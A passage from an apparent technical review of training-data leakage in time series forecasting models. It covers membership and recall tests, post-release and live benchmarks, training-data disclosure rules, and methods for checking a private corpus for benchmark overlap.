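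Testers usually estimate a test's false-positive rate by running it on other data known to be absent from the corpus, but this doesn't measure the rate for the suspect dataset. Zhang and colleagues imagine a dataset on which half of all models not trained on it would have a low loss by chance, while every other unseen dataset always has a high loss. The false-positive rate for that dataset is one half, but the estimate from the other datasets is zero. TSFMAudit's threshold has this weakness because it is based on how the model responds to other unseen datasets, not on how a model that wasn't trained on the suspect dataset would respond to it.

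They also criticise more careful choices of unseen data. They say that matching members and non-members reduces the differences between them but produces a test that has little power and applies to few cases. A writer's unpublished drafts are an imperfect comparison for the published text, because publication changes what other people write, and a model can learn from that writing. Benchmark data has the same problem, because other archives copy it once it is public.

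Zhang and colleagues accept tests in which the version a developer could have seen was chosen at random. If a publisher picks one of *N* equally likely versions of a text at random, a model that never trained on the published version has at most a *k*/*N* chance of ranking it among the top *k*. A benchmark designer could, for example, make 1,000 copies of a series with different small random disturbances and publish one at random. A model that had not seen the published copy would have a one in 1,000 chance of fitting it best. This test cannot help with the Monash archive, which is already public, and it could miss real exposure if the disturbances are too small to affect what the model learns. Zhang and colleagues also accept extraction, in which a model reproduces a long passage that it could hardly have guessed.

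### New evidence from 2026

Two studies from October 2026 used OLMo 2, a language model with fully public training data. One of them, *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), matched texts from the training data with texts outside it on vocabulary and, where possible, on date and quality. A classifier given only the words then had an AUROC of 0.50, no better than chance. The best of 18 membership tests averaged 0.68. When Shi and colleagues undid the matching, the AUROC of some tests changed by as much as 0.42, far more than the best test's 0.18 advantage over chance.

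Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, did what Zhang and colleagues had said outsiders could not do. They paired 7,814 documents with others of similar type, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair to add to the training text. They then repeated the last 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2's training and compared the result with the released model. The two models had trained on the same text in the same order, apart from the added documents.

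A single exposure to a new document slightly but consistently raised the probability the model gave its text. In 85% of pairs, the added document gained more than its partner. But the gain varied so much between documents that the test was poor at judging individual ones. With a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen documents, the test detected 3.8% of the added ones, and a refined version detected 8.8%. For scientific papers, the detection rate rose from 6% after one exposure to 79% after eight.

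Collections were far easier to judge. A test needed only 13 matched pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting that the added documents had been in training. It needed 14 pairs when the reference was a model trained on the same data in a different order, and 87 when it was the published model from before the last training stage. Tests without a reference model performed close to chance. The score in *OLMo-Detect* may be somewhat higher because that benchmark did not match for difficulty.

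This is encouraging for forecasting, where the question is usually about exposure to a whole dataset. Chronos's training data and settings are public, so an auditor could retrain it without a suspect dataset and use the retrained model as a close reference. TimesFM's description is too brief to allow this.

Banaei and colleagues also found that scientific papers they had never added to the training text still gained 0.042 in log-probability per token, because the model had trained on other scientific papers. That is nearly twice the 0.023 that a paper gained from being in the training text itself. When they compared 13 unseen papers with unseen posts from a question-and-answer site, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time. In a forecasting audit, the same test could wrongly identify data from an unseen grid as training data if the model had trained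 on many other power grids. Adding more series would only increase the statistical confidence in the wrong result, so the comparison series must come from the same domain, and ideally the same network and period.

A negative result needs equal care, because a test may miss data to which the model had little exposure. For example, detectors missed the rain gauge data in the Chronos corpus but found planted copies.

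### Recall tests for language models

Testers can check a language model used for forecasting more directly, by asking it for the values it would have to forecast. *NumLeak* (Kotawala, 2026) gave models only the name of a public series and a month, with no history to forecast from. For the monthly return of the American stock market above the Treasury bill rate, Claude Opus 4.7's answers had a correlation of 0.99 with the true values, and 60% were within a quarter of a percentage point. It did much worse on five less famous series from the same library, which suggests that it was recalling values rather than using general knowledge of market data.

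Such knowledge can contaminate a forecast that never mentions the series. Kotawala asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate stock market sentiment for given months, and the ratings had a correlation of 0.74 with the actual returns. Kotawala then regressed the ratings on the model's own recalled returns. The part of the ratings that the recalled returns could not explain had a correlation of only 0.02 with the actual returns.

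*Recall Residualisation*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, applied the procedure to five language models and four public benchmarks. Correlations as high as 0.93 fell to 0.17 or less, and the paper calls what is left "decontaminated skill".

That name is too strong. When recall is almost perfect, removing everything the recalled values explain also removes nearly everything the true values explain, including any real skill. Suppose an honest forecaster's predictions had a correlation of 0.74 with the outcomes, and the forecaster could later recall those outcomes with a correlation of 0.98. If the two sets of errors were unrelated, the procedure would reduce the forecaster's correlation to about 0.04. The conclusion in Kotawala's example is still sound, but for the simpler reason that the model received only a date and so had only memory to work from.

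*A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* avoids this problem by comparing cases with strong and weak recall. The tester gives the model a firm's name and a date, and records the probabilities of the answers "up", "down" and "unknown". The test uses the combined probability of "up" and "down" as its measure of recall. In a study of news headlines, the model's forecasts tracked stock returns more closely where this measure was high, as they would if the model were using memorised outcomes. According to a conference *Discussion* of the test, the measure collapsed for dates after the model's training cutoff, which links it to exposure. However, famous firms may be easier both to recall and to forecast, which could also explain the closer tracking.

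Most time series foundation models accept only numbers, so a tester cannot ask them about a particular date. *Recall Residualisation* ran such models on the same months and found them about as accurate as a simple autoregression on the latest value. The models evidently did not recall those series from the numbers alone, but this result does not show whether they would recall longer or more distinctive histories, such as the Seattle traffic data.

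### What access each test needs

An interface to a hosted model may return forecasts without the probabilities behind them, which rules out several tests and can hide memorisation. Kotawala trained a small language model on invented monthly values, each of which appeared five times in the training text. The model gave the true value the highest probability among the candidates 67% of the time, against 20% by chance, but its written answers had almost no correlation with the true values.

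| Test | What the tester needs | Possible with forecasts alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | Forecasts and the true values | Yes, using forecast error, but difficulty dominates |
| Min-K% | The probability of each observed value | No |
| Comparison with a reference model | The target's loss and a similar model without the data | In a rough form, if such a model exists |
| LiRA | The target's loss, similar data and many training runs | Only if the tester can imitate the training |
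| Order test | The probability of a whole file in different orders | No |
| ConStat | Scores on two benchmarks for the target and other models | Yes |
| TSFMAudit | Fine-tuning and the model's weights | No |
| Recall prompt | A model that accepts text; probabilities help | Not if the model accepts only numbers |
| Randomly chosen version | The target's loss on each version, and preparation before training | Yes, for future data |

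An auditor can run TSFMAudit on models with downloadable weights, such as Chronos, TimesFM, Moirai and Toto. A version that uses only the losses performs nearly as well as the full one, with an average MCC of 0.117. Customers could in principle run that version without access to the weights if a company let them fine-tune its hosted model.

A test like ConStat is the most practical option for TimeGPT. An outsider could run TimeGPT and a dozen open models on an older public benchmark and on new series from the same sources, then check whether TimeGPT does unusually well on the older data relative to the new. All of TimeGPT's forecasts would have to come from one version of the model, and Kotawala warns that hosted models can change. A large gap would be a good reason to question a zero-shot claim, although the cause could be tuning or domain familiarity rather than exposure to the test data.

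## Testing on data recorded after the model's release

A tester can evaluate a model on observations recorded after its release, without having to work out what its training corpus contains. The corpus of a model published in October 2025 cannot contain electricity prices from January 2026, whether the corpus is public or confidential.

### Two requirements for a fair test

Meyer and colleagues propose two requirements for evaluation along these lines:

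1. Developers may train on any data they like. Limits on training data would make the models worse, and nobody could enforce them when overlap is so hard to verify. Benchmark designers therefore have to keep training and test data apart, by choosing test data that could not plausibly be in any corpus.
2. The test period must start after the training data of every compared model ends. If the latest observation in any of the corpora comes from time *t*, all test observations must come from *t* + 1 or later.

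The second requirement also deals with indirect leakage. A model cannot learn about a crash from a German share index if the German prices in its corpus end before the crash. The date *t* moves forward whenever a model with more recent training data joins the comparison. Meyer and colleagues reject a single fixed date because developers would then have to stop training on recent data.

Many developers do not publish the dates of their training data, so *t* is often unknown. For weights that anyone can download, the release date is a safe substitute, because training must have ended by then. It is less safe for a hosted model such as TimeGPT, which its developer could change without renaming. A tester would have to collect such a model's forecasts before the outcomes are known.

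*Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) uses both an ordinary post-release test and a live test to evaluate forecasts of the carbon intensity of electricity in nine Nordic price zones. In the post-release test, the target hours come after the releases of Chronos-2 and of Timestral, a model from October 2026, but the outcomes were already known when the models ran. In the live test, a scheduled job makes each forecast a few hours after midnight from data that stops at midnight, while most of the 96 target hours are still in the future.

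Both designs prevent a model from having trained on the answers, but only the live one also prevents the tester from using the outcomes to choose series, dates or settings that suit a favoured model.

### A hold-out that starts in January 2026

Moghadasi and Ghaderi compared 13 forecasters on 2,254 series in seven groups, with every forecast starting on 1 January 2026. Four forecasters are classical methods fitted to each series separately, including Theta, a simple method that won the M3 forecasting competition. Three are machine learning models trained on data from the group being forecast, and six are pretrained.

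The main measure is a forecaster's average rank across the series in a group, with a test of whether the differences could be due to chance. Pretrained models won five groups: weather, air quality, and daily, weekly and monthly Wikipedia page views. Theta ranked first on Danish electricity data, although the best pretrained models were statistically tied with it. On exchange rates, there were no statistically significant differences among the 13 methods, which included the seasonal naive forecast.

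The table gives the lowest MASE in each category. The last column uses either the classical method or the one trained on the group's data, whichever did better.

| Group | Pretrained | Classical | Trained on the group | Gain over classical | Gain over best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, daily | 0.689 | 0.928 | 0.870 | 26% | 21% |
| Wikipedia, weekly | 1.073 | 1.499 | 1.202 | 28% | 11% |
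| Wikipedia, monthly | 0.620 | 0.746 | 0.786 | 17% | 17% |
| Weather, hourly | 1.043 | 1.191 | 1.093 | 12% | 5% |
| Air quality, hourly | 0.895 | 1.024 | 0.903 | 13% | 1% |
| Electricity, hourly | 1.155 | 1.045 | 1.227 | −11% | −11% |
| Exchange rates, daily | 2.390 | 2.405 | 2.539 | 1% | 1% |

Moghadasi and Ghaderi emphasise the pretrained models' 28% gain over classical methods on weekly page views. The gain falls to 11% against an LSTM, an older type of neural network, trained on the same weekly series. The classical methods were also handicapped on weekly data. Searching for a 52-week season exhausted the computer's memory, so they ran without a yearly cycle and could not use the same weeks of the previous year as a guide. On air quality, the pretrained models have almost no advantage over N-BEATS, a neural network trained on that group of series.

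The hourly results for weather, air quality and electricity all come from 48-hour forecasts covering 1 and 2 January 2026. Electricity use on New Year's Day differs from that of an ordinary Thursday, and the models were given only the previous 12 weeks of data, which included Christmas but not a New Year's Day. Theta might not win in a normal week. Adding more cities would not make the weather results much more reliable, because they would all cover the same two days. Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that using several starting dates would have been better.

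The paper also wrongly states that all six pretrained models came out before the test period. Jain and Sen announced TimesFM 3.0 on 31 August 2026, the last day of the eight-month test on monthly data. The test data is free of overlap with this model's training data only if Google Research's stated training cutoffs are correct and the undated augmented data is no more recent.

Excluding TimesFM 3.0 would still leave five wins. It had the lowest MASE only on daily and weekly page views, and TimesFM 2.5, released in September 2025, had the next lowest on both.

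### Did TimesFM do well on Wikipedia because it trained on Wikipedia?

TimesFM 2.5's training corpus included more than a decade of Wikipedia page views, though it cannot have included any from 2026. Moghadasi and Ghaderi argue that this exposure, more than general forecasting skill, explains why the largest gains were on Wikipedia. They first checked whether properties of the series could explain the pattern, and found that they did not. Weather has much stronger seasonal cycles than page views but a smaller gain, and exchange rates are about as irregular as page views but show no gain.

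They then ranked the six pretrained models against one another on every series. On average, the two TimesFM models placed 0.53 places ahead of the three Chronos models on the Wikipedia series and 0.09 places ahead on the other series. All six models forecast the same series, so a series that is hard for all of them does not affect the comparison. The effect is modest. If a Wikipedia series and a non-Wikipedia series are picked at random, TimesFM's lead is larger on the Wikipedia series about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

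All three model families trained on Wikipedia page views, although Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe TimesFM as "the model with Wikipedia in its corpus". *Chronos-2* (2025), the paper on Amazon's model, lists 100,000 Wikipedia series at hourly, daily and weekly frequencies. *FlowState* (2025) lists 47,675 daily Wikipedia series in GIFT-Eval Pretrain, which Moirai 2.0 trained on. The families differ in how much Wikipedia data they used. The daily series in Amazon's original collection add up to about 274 million values, while TimesFM's developers describe around 100 billion across four frequencies.

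Two of the study's results fit the familiarity explanation badly. One is the gain over the best rival on the weather group, which was only 5%. The weather data come from ERA5, and this domain is familiar too, because GIFT-Eval Pretrain contains ERA5 data and the Chronos corpus contains a dataset derived from ERA5. Familiarity may matter less where a series is so regular that a model can learn its pattern from recent history.

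The other is monthly page views. TimesFM trained on them and *Chronos-2* lists none at that frequency, so if familiarity caused TimesFM's lead, the lead should be largest there, but it is the smallest of the three. In the ranking of all 13 forecasters, the TimesFM models average 1.3 places ahead of the Chronos models on daily page views, 0.9 on weekly and 0.3 on monthly. On monthly views, Chronos-2 is narrowly ahead of both TimesFM models. Chronos may have learned enough about monthly views from daily and weekly ones, or the single starting date may have produced an odd result. The evidence that familiarity caused TimesFM's lead is suggestive at most, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi themselves call it an association.

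### Evidence from image models

In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) measured the effect of familiarity more directly in image models. They counted how often about 4,000 concepts, such as particular animals or objects, appeared in five collections of training images and captions, and compared these counts with the zero-shot performance of 34 models. Performance on a concept rose by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in its frequency.

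The relationship remained when they controlled for close resemblance between training and test images. This agrees with the CLIP retraining experiment, where removing the nearest matches to the test images hurt performance little because CLIP had still trained on many other pictures of the same things. Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025) later tested CLIP on combinations of objects that never appeared together in its training data, and could predict its performance from how often each object appeared in that data.

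If forecasting models follow a similar rule, the amount of training data from a domain would matter even when every model has some. A gap like that between 274 million and 100 billion page-view counts could then produce a visible lead. This is harder to test for time series, which have no captions where a program can search for "bursty web traffic" and count the examples. A researcher would have to define the patterns first and then search for them in the numbers.

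### Is familiarity leakage or the purpose of pretraining?

Meyer and colleagues' first requirement allows a developer to train on any amount of Wikipedia data, provided the data ends before the test period. A forecaster in 2026 has access to page views from 2023 but not to next month's, so a model trained on the older data has no unfair advantage.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi regard a model's familiarity with a type of data as a weaker but more persistent form of contamination. Testing on later data rules out memorised answers, but the model still benefits from having trained on the same kind of data. They want benchmarks to hold out whole domains as well as dates.

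The two positions suit different uses of a model. For someone forecasting a website's traffic, a model's training on billions of page views is an advantage, and a post-release test on page views is the right evidence. A hospital that wants to forecast admissions needs to know how the model does on data unlike its corpus. If familiarity accounts for much of the score, an average over web traffic, weather and electricity would overstate the model's likely accuracy for the hospital. Calling familiarity "leakage" therefore goes too far, but a claim that a model works on *any* new series needs a test on unfamiliar domains, which newer data from familiar domains cannot provide.

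For such a test, developers would have to disclose which domains they trained on and how much data came from each. Google's dated entry for page views provides nearly enough detail, unlike the term "augmented data", and outsiders cannot classify a confidential corpus. Researchers would also have to agree on where a domain ends. For example, Google searches for a film and views of its Wikipedia page are separate datasets, but both jump in the week of the premiere.

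The comparison would need some domains familiar only to one model and others familiar only to its rival. Otherwise, a model that is simply better could appear to benefit from familiarity. Wikipedia is a poor choice because all three families trained on it. Better domains are hard to find because developers have already collected the data that is easiest for a benchmark designer to collect.

It would be useful to add a model trained only on synthetic series, such as TempoPFN, to the January hold-out test, because it has not trained on recorded data from any domain. If it trailed TimesFM by much more on page views than on air quality, that would strengthen the case that training on page views helps TimesFM forecast them. Google could test this more directly by retraining TimesFM without page views.

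### Benchmarks that rely on unused datasets

TIME and *TempusBench* use datasets that model developers are unlikely to have trained on. For TIME, Qiao and colleagues took datasets from government portals, industrial and academic partners, open repositories and forecasting competitions. They call a dataset fresh if earlier benchmarks have never or rarely used it, even if its observations are years old. TIME therefore makes direct leakage unlikely, but it may not meet Meyer and colleagues' second requirement, that the test period come after the training data.

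Li and colleagues treated TIME as certainly free of leakage for the six models they audited, because its designers collected and organised the datasets after those models were released. That is slightly too confident, since a developer could have downloaded the same observations earlier from the original public source.

Qiao and colleagues found that Chronos-2, TimesFM 2.5 and TiRex had the lowest errors of the 12 models they tested, and that newer versions of a model consistently beat older ones. They conclude that recent progress is real and not just a better fit to old benchmarks. This is reasonable for those 12 models because they all predate the benchmark. TimesFM 3.0's first place on TIME is weaker evidence because Google released the model months after the datasets became public.

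*TempusBench* has the same weakness. Its designers offer a "live" leaderboard, but the test datasets are fixed. According to Meyer and colleagues, they also propose evaluation on incoming data.

### TS-Arena

*TS-Arena* (2025) describes a platform, partly built by the same Paderborn researchers as the lineage audit, that meets both of Meyer and colleagues' requirements. It runs 14 forecasting challenges on 186 energy series from Germany, Finland and the United States. Each challenge has a new round every day:

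1. The platform sends participants the latest 1,000 values of each series.
2. Participants submit forecasts for the next day, in steps of 15 minutes, or for the next three days, in steps of an hour.
3. The platform stops accepting forecasts before the next value appears, which leaves 14 minutes for the 15-minute series.
4. When the outcomes are in, it calculates each model's MASE.

It also stores every value as it stood at the time, because grid operators later correct their data. Researchers can then check which data were available to a model when it made its forecast.

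The researchers produced the first published results by running the models on 2025 data afterwards, without registering the forecasts in advance as this procedure requires. They tested each model only on data from its release date onwards, so none could have trained on the test values, which number 3.9 million in total.

Each model has an Elo score, as in chess, based on which of two models had the lower error in each round that both entered. Chronos-2 came first with 1,289, followed by TiRex with 1,270 and the small Moirai 2.0 with 1,263. On the usual chess scale, a 19-point lead means Chronos-2 would beat TiRex in about 53% of rounds. The seasonal naive forecast scored 922, so Chronos-2 would beat it in about 89% of rounds. Pretrained models are clearly useful on new energy data, although the test does not show which of the leaders is best.

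The average errors in the same table cover different seasons, because TiRex entered in May and Chronos-2 in October. TiRex has the lowest MASE, 0.682 against 0.732 for Chronos-2. The paper attributes this to steadier forecasts, but the difference in seasons may also affect the gap. The Elo comparison avoids this problem by using only shared rounds.

The paper's confidence intervals have a different flaw, which is that they measure how much a rating depends on the order of the rounds but not how much it might change in another year. The researchers calculated them by replaying the same rounds in 500 random orders. They write that readers can tell from wide intervals to be cautious about newcomers, but Chronos-2, with 1,488 rounds, has an interval about as wide as that of a Chronos-Bolt model with 5,090 rounds.

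TS-Arena's list of entrants, *Models*, includes 27 versions of foundation models. TimesFM 3.0, Toto 2.0 and TimeGPT are not among them, so the platform provides no evidence yet on the current GIFT-Eval leader or the best-known model with an undisclosed corpus.

### FUTURE-TS and other live benchmarks

TSFM.ai, a company that hosts forecasting models, runs a benchmark that covers a broader range of subjects. *FUTURE-TS Empirical Benchmarking* (LePage and Hultgren, 2026) reports a run from 4 June 2026 that scored 47 models across 15 tasks, including unemployment, river flow, hospital visits and subway use. The largest Toto 2.0 model came first.

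Toto's first place depends heavily on a small part of the data. The benchmark weights public development tasks at 25%, hidden archived tasks at 35% and live tasks at 40%. The only three live tasks cover carbon dioxide levels, pedestrian counts in Melbourne and complaints to New York's city hotline. Multiplying their series, horizons and forecast dates gives 222 of the 2,382 test values, so 9% of the values account for 40% of the score. Toto led the live tasks but came eighth on the development tasks. A small version of MOMENT won the hotline task but ranks 46th of 47 overall.

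Chronos-2 has the best average rank across tasks, but its interval runs from 4th to 14th place, and LePage and Hultgren warn against reading much into the exact order. They also acknowledge that the run does not rule out that the models trained on the test data, because developers have not yet confirmed what data they used. The rules on FUTURE-TS's website require that the test values were unavailable when the developer finished the model, but the same page lists fixed submission windows and repeated live rounds as future work.

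The setup, which gave each model at most 288 past values, probably explains some of the low scores. A PatchTST-FM model came 45th, although a model from the same family is second on GIFT-Eval. Leakage is unlikely to explain a fall that large.

*Impermanent* (2026) extends live testing to software development. Models forecast activity on GitHub, such as new stars and bug reports, before it happens, and the benchmark tracks whether their accuracy and ranking hold up over time. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) points out that forecasting suits live testing unusually well, because new test data keeps arriving without anyone having to write questions.

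### Language models before and after their cutoff

A post-release test shows how well a model performs without leakage, but not how much leakage helped it on older data. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation*, estimated the effect of leakage on two language models by comparing test periods before and after June 2024, the knowledge cutoff of both models. Their benchmark, TimesX, combines 190 series with text about related events, and they used 120 series on the popularity of Google searches for this comparison.

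| Model | Type | MASE before | MASE after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Language model | 0.514 | 0.594 | +16% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Language model | 0.606 | 0.681 | +12% |
| TimesFM 2.5 | Forecasting model | 0.563 | 0.573 | +2% |
| Moirai 2.0 | Forecasting model | 0.691 | 0.696 | +1% |

The paper says Gemini's error rose by 14.8%, which does not quite match its own scores. The result is convincing because the errors of the two forecasting models each changed by less than 2%, and they should have risen too if searches had become harder to predict after June 2024. Gemini was also more accurate than TimesFM before the cutoff but less accurate afterwards.

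Gemini could have done better on the earlier period without having memorised search figures. Its input also included text about the series, and its training data may have covered what happened next, such as how a product launch went. Memorised figures and information about later events would both inflate the score, because a real forecaster would have neither.

Liu and colleagues write that the two forecasting models' published training data rules out leakage in either period. That is true of search data, since TimesFM's search data ends in 2022 and the benchmark's evaluation data begins in 2023. But TimesFM also trained on Wikipedia views up to November 2023, and people often search for a topic in the same weeks they read about it. Such indirect leakage would have lowered TimesFM's error in the earlier period. The small change between periods suggests that any benefit was slight, although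 the paper gives no margin of error. Several of the paper's authors also helped develop TimesFM.

### What post-release tests cost

The need to wait for outcomes limits the forecast horizons that can be tested. Moghadasi and Ghaderi wanted to forecast 18 months of page views, the usual horizon for monthly data, but only eight months had passed. A full 18-month test of TimesFM 2.5 would run until March 2027, but its successor came out in August 2026. Live benchmarks therefore concentrate on horizons of hours and days, which are of little help to people who plan years ahead. Older archives remain the main source of evidence on long horizons, despite their overlaps with training data.

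Only some organisations publish data promptly and free of charge, which limits the number of series. Two of the groups in the January hold-out have fewer than 50 series, and TS-Arena covers only energy. The series are also often correlated, since one cold spell can affect every grid in a region, so they provide less information than the same number of independent series would.

A shared test also has to start later when a newer model is added. A strict version of the January hold-out that included TimesFM 3.0 would have to start in September 2026, and by early December it would have three complete months of data. TS-Arena's pairwise ratings reduce this problem because a new model needs new data only for its own comparisons, and the older models keep their results. But the platform also publishes its past data every quarter so that researchers can test new models offline. A model released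 after a quarter's data is published could have trained on it, so the offline tests can't guarantee, as the live ones do, that the model hasn't seen the test data.

Refreshing a benchmark can be inexpensive. Liu and colleagues put the cost of gathering three months of new text for TimesX at about $0.70 per series, or $133 for all 190.

Finally, a model's error may be higher on data from after its release because the model has lost the benefit of leakage or because the new period is harder to forecast. The later rain data that Yang and colleagues set aside was instead easier to forecast, for reasons unrelated to training, which could have hidden a leak. Comparing several models over the same two periods, as Liu and colleagues did, controls for changes that affect all of them equally. But the new period may still suit one model's strengths, and only testing on more periods can show whether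 it does.

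## Checking a corpus that stays secret

Even with tests on new data, zero-shot claims about most older archives and most long forecast horizons depend on what developers disclose about their training data. A developer who won't publish a corpus can still offer evidence about it, from a simple overlap figure to a technical check of which files went into training. The value of this evidence depends on what it proves and whom outsiders still have to trust.

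### Overlap figures from language-model developers

Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2024), a different team from the one that criticised membership tests, ask for the simplest of these offers in *Language model developers should report train-test overlap*. They argue that a developer who publishes a score on a public test set should also either release the training data or report how much of the test set that data contains, much as statisticians report confidence intervals.

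Zhang and colleagues checked the leading models of 30 developers in 2024 and found that nine met this standard. Four of these, including OLMo and Pythia, had open training data. For the other five, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, the developers had published an overlap analysis or explained how they filtered out test data. Zhang and colleagues did not grade these methods, which they call inconsistent, opaque and often not comprehensive.

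OpenAI published overlap figures for GPT-4 and claimed that the model's results on Codeforces, a programming contest site, were free of contamination. A later test found that GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones. Zhang and colleagues use this case to argue for reporting overlap, but it is also evidence that a developer can report overlap and still miss some, so the method of checking matters too.

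The figures are also hard to compare. Developers match different lengths of text, OpenAI compares characters while others compare words or parts of words, and some allow inexact matches. Zhang and colleagues tried to persuade developers to run shared scripts on shared benchmarks. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few others did, which the paper attributes to a lack of incentives.

Reporting of train-test overlap had not improved by December 2025. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, including for the first time whether a company measures and discloses overlap between its training and test data. None did so adequately. Alibaba, Meta, OpenAI and Writer had all met the 2024 standard with earlier models, so either their reporting got worse or the index is stricter. On average, companies earned 15% of the points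 for describing the properties of their training data and 31% for explaining how they acquired it. IBM did not report overlap, although it earned full marks in both of these areas and 95 points overall.

The index scores each company's flagship model, so it does not cover the forecasting models from Google, IBM and Amazon. For each test dataset, a useful overlap report on those models would give the share of test windows with a match in the corpus and show whether the search allowed for rescaling and resampling. It would also give the last date in each source. Kong and colleagues would extend this reporting to synthetic generators and to how a benchmark splits its data. A developer could publish all this without releasing any private series, but readers would have to trust the search.

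### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027. The AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. According to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026), the parts of the Act that were recently postponed concern high-risk systems, not these summaries. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August.

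The rule almost certainly does not cover time series foundation models. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes a general-purpose model as one that took more than 10²³ operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The largest original Chronos model took about 1.3 × 10²⁰ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per training value. The threshold is nearly 800 times higher, and Chronos generates only numbers. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* lists weather forecasting among the specialised uses that fall outside the definition even when a model exceeds the threshold. The rule does cover language models that people also use for forecasting, such as Gemini.

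The summaries could not show whether a model trained on a particular test set. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) requires a provider to name a public dataset only if it exceeds 3% of the public data of its type. For 100 billion points of public time series, the threshold would be 3 billion points, about 200 times the size of the hourly Traffic dataset that Google listed for TimesFM. Google's voluntary list was therefore more detailed than the template would have required. A provider might have to name a bundle such as GIFT-Eval Pretrain, but not the datasets inside it.

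The template requires even less about private data. For commercially licensed data, the provider states only that it has such licences and whether the data are text, images or something else. It can describe other private third-party datasets in general terms, unless their use is already public knowledge. The AI Office can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it will not check whether specific content was in the training data.

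A field for the month when the provider last collected training data would help forecasters. Meyer and colleagues need that date to compare models fairly.

Early compliance was poor. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports a search for summaries in January 2026, before enforcement began. The search found four, along with a Microsoft document that resembled one, and nothing from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI or xAI. The paper grades the five documents on up to 242 points. Bria AI, which makes image models, scored 95% for usefulness with a summary that describes only licensed data, and the template asks for little about such data. A provider can therefore fill in the template well and still leave outsiders unable to check for overlap.

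California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets, including the datasets' sources or owners, approximate size and period of collection. The law's definition of generative AI centres on synthetic content such as text, images, video and audio. Legislators probably did not have forecasting in mind, although a simulated future path of electricity demand is arguably synthetic content. Even if the law covers forecasting models, a high-level summary would not identify individual test series.

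### Searching a private corpus

Someone who needs to know whether a particular test set is in a corpus has to search the corpus itself. The table compares ways to do this without publishing the data, and includes a check on the training process.

| Check | What a clean result shows | What outsiders must trust | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search by the developer | The developer reports no match | The developer's honesty and method | One pass over the corpus |
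| Search by an outside auditor | The files supplied contain no match of the kinds sought | The auditor, and the developer's word that the files are complete | The search, plus a secure way to give access |
| Comparison of fingerprints | No fingerprints match | The developer's word that it fingerprinted every file | Storage, and a risk of missing altered copies |
| Search inside secure hardware | An agreed program found no match in the files supplied | The chip's maker, the program and the completeness of the files | Protected machines and a review of the code |
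| Check of the training record | The weights fit the declared data, apart from small additions | A verifier who sees the data, code and weights | At least 1.3% of the original computation |

Fingerprints let an outsider look for matches without seeing the series. They rely on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short code. The same data always give the same code, while a change to one digit gives an unrelated one. A search could work as follows:

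1. The auditor cuts each test series into blocks of, say, 64 values and hashes each block.
2. The developer slides a 64-value window along every training series, one step at a time, and hashes the contents at each step. A copied block will then match wherever it starts.
3. A program compares the two lists of codes.

GIFT-Eval's evaluation data would produce about 2.8 million codes, and a corpus of 230 billion values would produce nearly 230 billion codes. At eight bytes each, the corpus codes would take up about 1.8 terabytes, which is manageable.

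Hashing only partly protects the corpus, because anyone who holds the codes can hash a guess and look for it in the list. A flat stretch of telemetry, for example, is easy to guess. Private set intersection reduces this risk. Each side scrambles its codes with a secret key and passes them to the other side, which scrambles them again with its own key. Two codes match after both scramblings only if they matched before, and neither side can test further guesses without the other's help.

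Altered copies are a bigger problem, because nearly identical series can have unrelated hashes. The grid loads in the earlier example (6,120, 6,340, 6,510 and 6,480 megawatts) become −1.6, −0.1, 1.0 and 0.8 when rescaled by their mean and standard deviation and rounded to one decimal. If another archive stores the loads in gigawatts as 6.1, 6.3, 6.5 and 6.5, the same steps give −1.5, −0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, so the hashes don't match.

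Smaller differences between copies prevent fewer matches. If each value has a 2% chance of rounding differently, about 27% of 64-value blocks will still match exactly (0.98⁶⁴), so a dataset with thousands of blocks would be easy to recognise. Coarser rounding would catch more copies but also produce more false matches.

Resampling adds more versions to hash. Five-minute readings can be averaged into hourly ones in 12 ways, depending on where the hour starts, and the developer would have to hash all 12 for that frequency alone. This method doesn't work on TSMixup's randomly weighted mixtures, so the developer has to hash the recordings before mixing them.

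A search for high correlation would handle rounding better, but it needs the actual values. Secure hardware can run this search without exposing the corpus to the auditor. The developer sends encrypted data to a processor with protected memory, which decrypts the data there and runs a program that both the developer and the auditor have inspected. The processor releases only the matches, along with a signed record of the program and the input files' hashes.

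All these searches examine only the files the developer supplies. A developer who overlooked a renamed copy of a test set would probably supply it with everything else, and a good search would find it, but a developer who wanted to cheat could leave it out.

### Linking the files to the model

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, address deliberate cheating with a protocol for checking that a declared dataset produced a given model. The developer first calculates a seed,

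*s* = *H*(*H*(*d*₁) ∘ *H*(*d*₂) ∘ … ∘ *H*(*d*ₙ) ∘ *r*),

where *H* is a hash function, *d*₁ to *d*ₙ are the training items, *r* is a random number that the developer chooses, and ∘ means joining codes end to end. The protocol then continues:

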